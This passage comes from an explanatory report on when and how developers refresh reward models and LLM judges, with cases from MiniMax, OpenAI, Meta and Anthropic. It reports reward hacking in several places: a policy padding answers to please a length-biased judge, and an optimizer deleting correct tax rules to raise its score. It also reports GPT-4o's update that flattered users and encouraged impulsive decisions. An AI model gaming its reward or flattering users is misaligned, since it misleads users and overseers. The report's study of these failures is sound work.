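The method gives the critic outside information without new human labels. However, learning to spot wrong answers in math may not help it spot flattery in an essay. The critic and the policy are also the same model, so they probably share blind spots. People still set part of the standard for subjective work, because Moonshot's staff write some of the rubrics, including ones for particular kinds of task. The company also has rubrics intended to prevent reward hacking.

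MiniMax updates its judge when monitoring finds a problem. The judge preferred longer answers regardless of the quality of their reasoning. Before training, the team tried to fix this with more varied data, adversarial examples and a different model design, but the policy often still learned to write longer answers. The team now monitors responses during training and recalibrates the judge as soon as they get longer without solving more tasks. This ties the refresh to the policy's behavior, but works only for biases the team already knows how to measure.

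### OpenAI's sycophantic update

A developer can also weaken a good evaluator without changing it. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

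According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

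In a hypothetical example, the primary signal gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.4, while the signal from user ratings gives them 0.3 and 0.9. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher, 0.86 to 0.50. If its weight falls to 40% and neither signal changes, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.58, and training favors flattery instead.

OpenAI's pre-release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI did try the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of rating that produced the new reward signal, so the trial was unlikely to expose the signal's error. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the numbers looked good.

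OpenAI began restoring the previous version on April 28, which took about a day. It has since said it would add tests for sycophancy and let behavior problems block a release even when user trials look good. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and because it had combined several changes, readers can't tell from it how much the user ratings contributed.

### Comparing scores from different evaluators

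Replacing a reward model interrupts the record of progress, because the old and new scores are on different scales. Suppose the old reward model gave the old policy an average score of 1.8, and the new one gives the new policy 1.1. The policy may still have improved, but to find out, the developer has to score both policies with both reward models. If the old reward model gives the old policy 1.8 and the new policy 2.9, and the new reward model gives them 0.9 and 1.1, then both models score the new policy higher.

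Training settings may need adjusting too. If a new reward model spreads its scores twice as widely, the same KL penalty restrains the policy only half as much. Meta rescaled Llama 2's reward scores partly for this reason. A new safety reward model would also need a new threshold for when to use its scores. Meta trained Llama 2 on the safety score instead of the helpfulness score whenever the safety score fell below 0.15. In Meta's tests, 89% of the responses below that threshold were unsafe, and the threshold caught 55% of all unsafe responses.

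Accuracy on new test sets can also mislead. It can fall even when the reward model has not become worse, because good responses are harder to rank. Anthropic's final reward model correctly predicted 74% of choices between early models' responses, but only 67% between responses from its later policies.

The choice of evaluator can change the conclusion. Llama 2's own reward models and GPT-4 both preferred Llama 2's answers to ChatGPT's, and GPT-4 did so a little more than 60% of the time. Human evaluators, judging answers to different prompts, preferred the largest Llama 2 model in 36% of cases and ChatGPT in 32.5%, and called the other 31.5% ties.

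Having people compare each version with the same opponent avoids much of this difficulty. Meta did this with GPT-4o as the opponent before its social chatbot launched. People preferred version 3 to GPT-4o in 37.4% of cases and version 7 in 46.2%. Meta also compared each version with the one before it. People preferred the newer version only 50% to 53% of the time, while the reward models scored it higher 54% to 58% of the time. The reward models therefore overstated progress even when training had gone well.

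### Measuring agreement with people again

A developer who changes an evaluator should check again how well it agrees with people. Nie and colleagues found that one label per pair of responses was too noisy to show that training had improved their reward model. They had three annotators judge each pair. On a test set with one randomly chosen label per pair, the model's accuracy was 59.0% before training and between 58.9% and 60.2% afterward. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, it rose from 66.8% to about 71%. A useful test therefore takes about three times as many judgments, and the developer then discards the pairs on which annotators disagree.

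Repeated tuning can also make an evaluator look better than it is. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a judge that rated code quality from 1 to 5. After tuning on 15 code directories, the judge exactly matched the reference ratings for 80% of them. With the same instructions, it matched only 51.9% of the full set of 54. The 54 appear to include the tuning set, in which case the judge matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

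Wahi attributes the difference to overfitting, which probably explains a large part of it. But human engineers rated only 15 of the 54 directories. A stronger model rated the other 39, after being tuned until its ratings were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average. The judge may sometimes have disagreed with that model where an engineer would have agreed with the judge.

Luck could have contributed too. A judge with a true match rate of 52% would match at least 12 of 15 directories about 2.5% of the time. Such a result becomes more likely if a developer tries several sets of instructions and keeps the best. The 80% figure is therefore weak evidence of how well the judge would do on new code, whatever caused the drop.

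Further revisions did little to improve the judge. Agreement on the full set fell from 46.3% at the start to 42.6% by the fifth round, despite stricter definitions and special rules for known defects. In the sixth round, Wahi made the judge explain its reasoning before giving a score, and agreement rose to 51.9%. This was a gain of only three directories from the start, but it fits Zhou's finding that changing a judge's procedure can help more than rewording its instructions.

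Even an accurate measure of agreement may not identify the best evaluator for training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares policies trained against different judges. With a specially trained judge that reasoned before answering, the policy's gold rating peaked at 803 but fell to 501 by step 460. With an off-the-shelf version of the judge, the policy's rating was 542 at that step. The specially trained judge was the better choice for a developer who stopped training in time. In a separate test, the judge with the highest accuracy on fixed examples was not the best one to train against. A developer may therefore need a trial training run as well as new human labels, which would make each refresh more expensive.

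### Losing old fixes

An update can also undo earlier improvements. Llama 2's third version got worse at writing rhymes after Meta trained it only on responses from the second. Meta then added the best responses from all earlier versions and reported that this solved the problem. In this case the policy got worse, but a reward model trained only on recent comparisons runs a similar risk.

Bad reference labels can also cause a fix to be removed. In one of Wahi's contract-review systems, a data error marked an agreement as compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. An automatic optimizer then deleted the correct tax rules from the reviewing model's instructions because this raised the model's score, even though it made the model worse at reviewing contracts.

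Software engineers protect old fixes with regression tests, which recheck past failures after every change. *Reward Engine* (2026) applies this idea to rewards. Every repair has to pass the accumulated test cases, and the reward then stays frozen while in use. Wahi's system also reversed any change that lowered the pass rate on its training cases. It reversed six changes in about 50 rounds, including one that had lowered the rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Such tests are worthwhile, but they protect only the fixes recorded as test cases.

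### Why company reports cannot settle how often to refresh

Meta tested its social chatbot on randomly assigned users, so it could measure the effect of each new version quite well. But a version could combine retrained reward models with new training data and new features, which made the effect of the reward models hard to isolate. Much of version 10's gain, for example, came from a feature that added images to conversations without the user asking. South Korea's simultaneous audit reforms made the effect of mandatory auditor rotation hard to isolate for the same reason.

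The team did isolate the effect of fresh prompts by training two policies from the same starting point, one on prompts from the latest model's conversations and the other on prompts from earlier versions. Engagement depth was 10.6% higher with the recent prompts. This supports keeping training prompts up to date, but it doesn't show what a newer reward model would add.

Companies also choose what to publish. OpenAI explained the GPT-4o failure after it had reached the public, while a company that catches a similar problem before release has little reason to report it. Most detailed accounts come from developers of open models, and Anthropic's account is from 2022, so they may not describe current practice at the leading labs.

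Meta could test whether refreshing its reward model helps by using the method it used for prompts. It would train two policies from the same starting point on the same prompts, one against its newest reward model and the other against a three-month-old one. It could then give each policy to a random group of users and have independent annotators compare the responses, since engagement alone might favor flattery.
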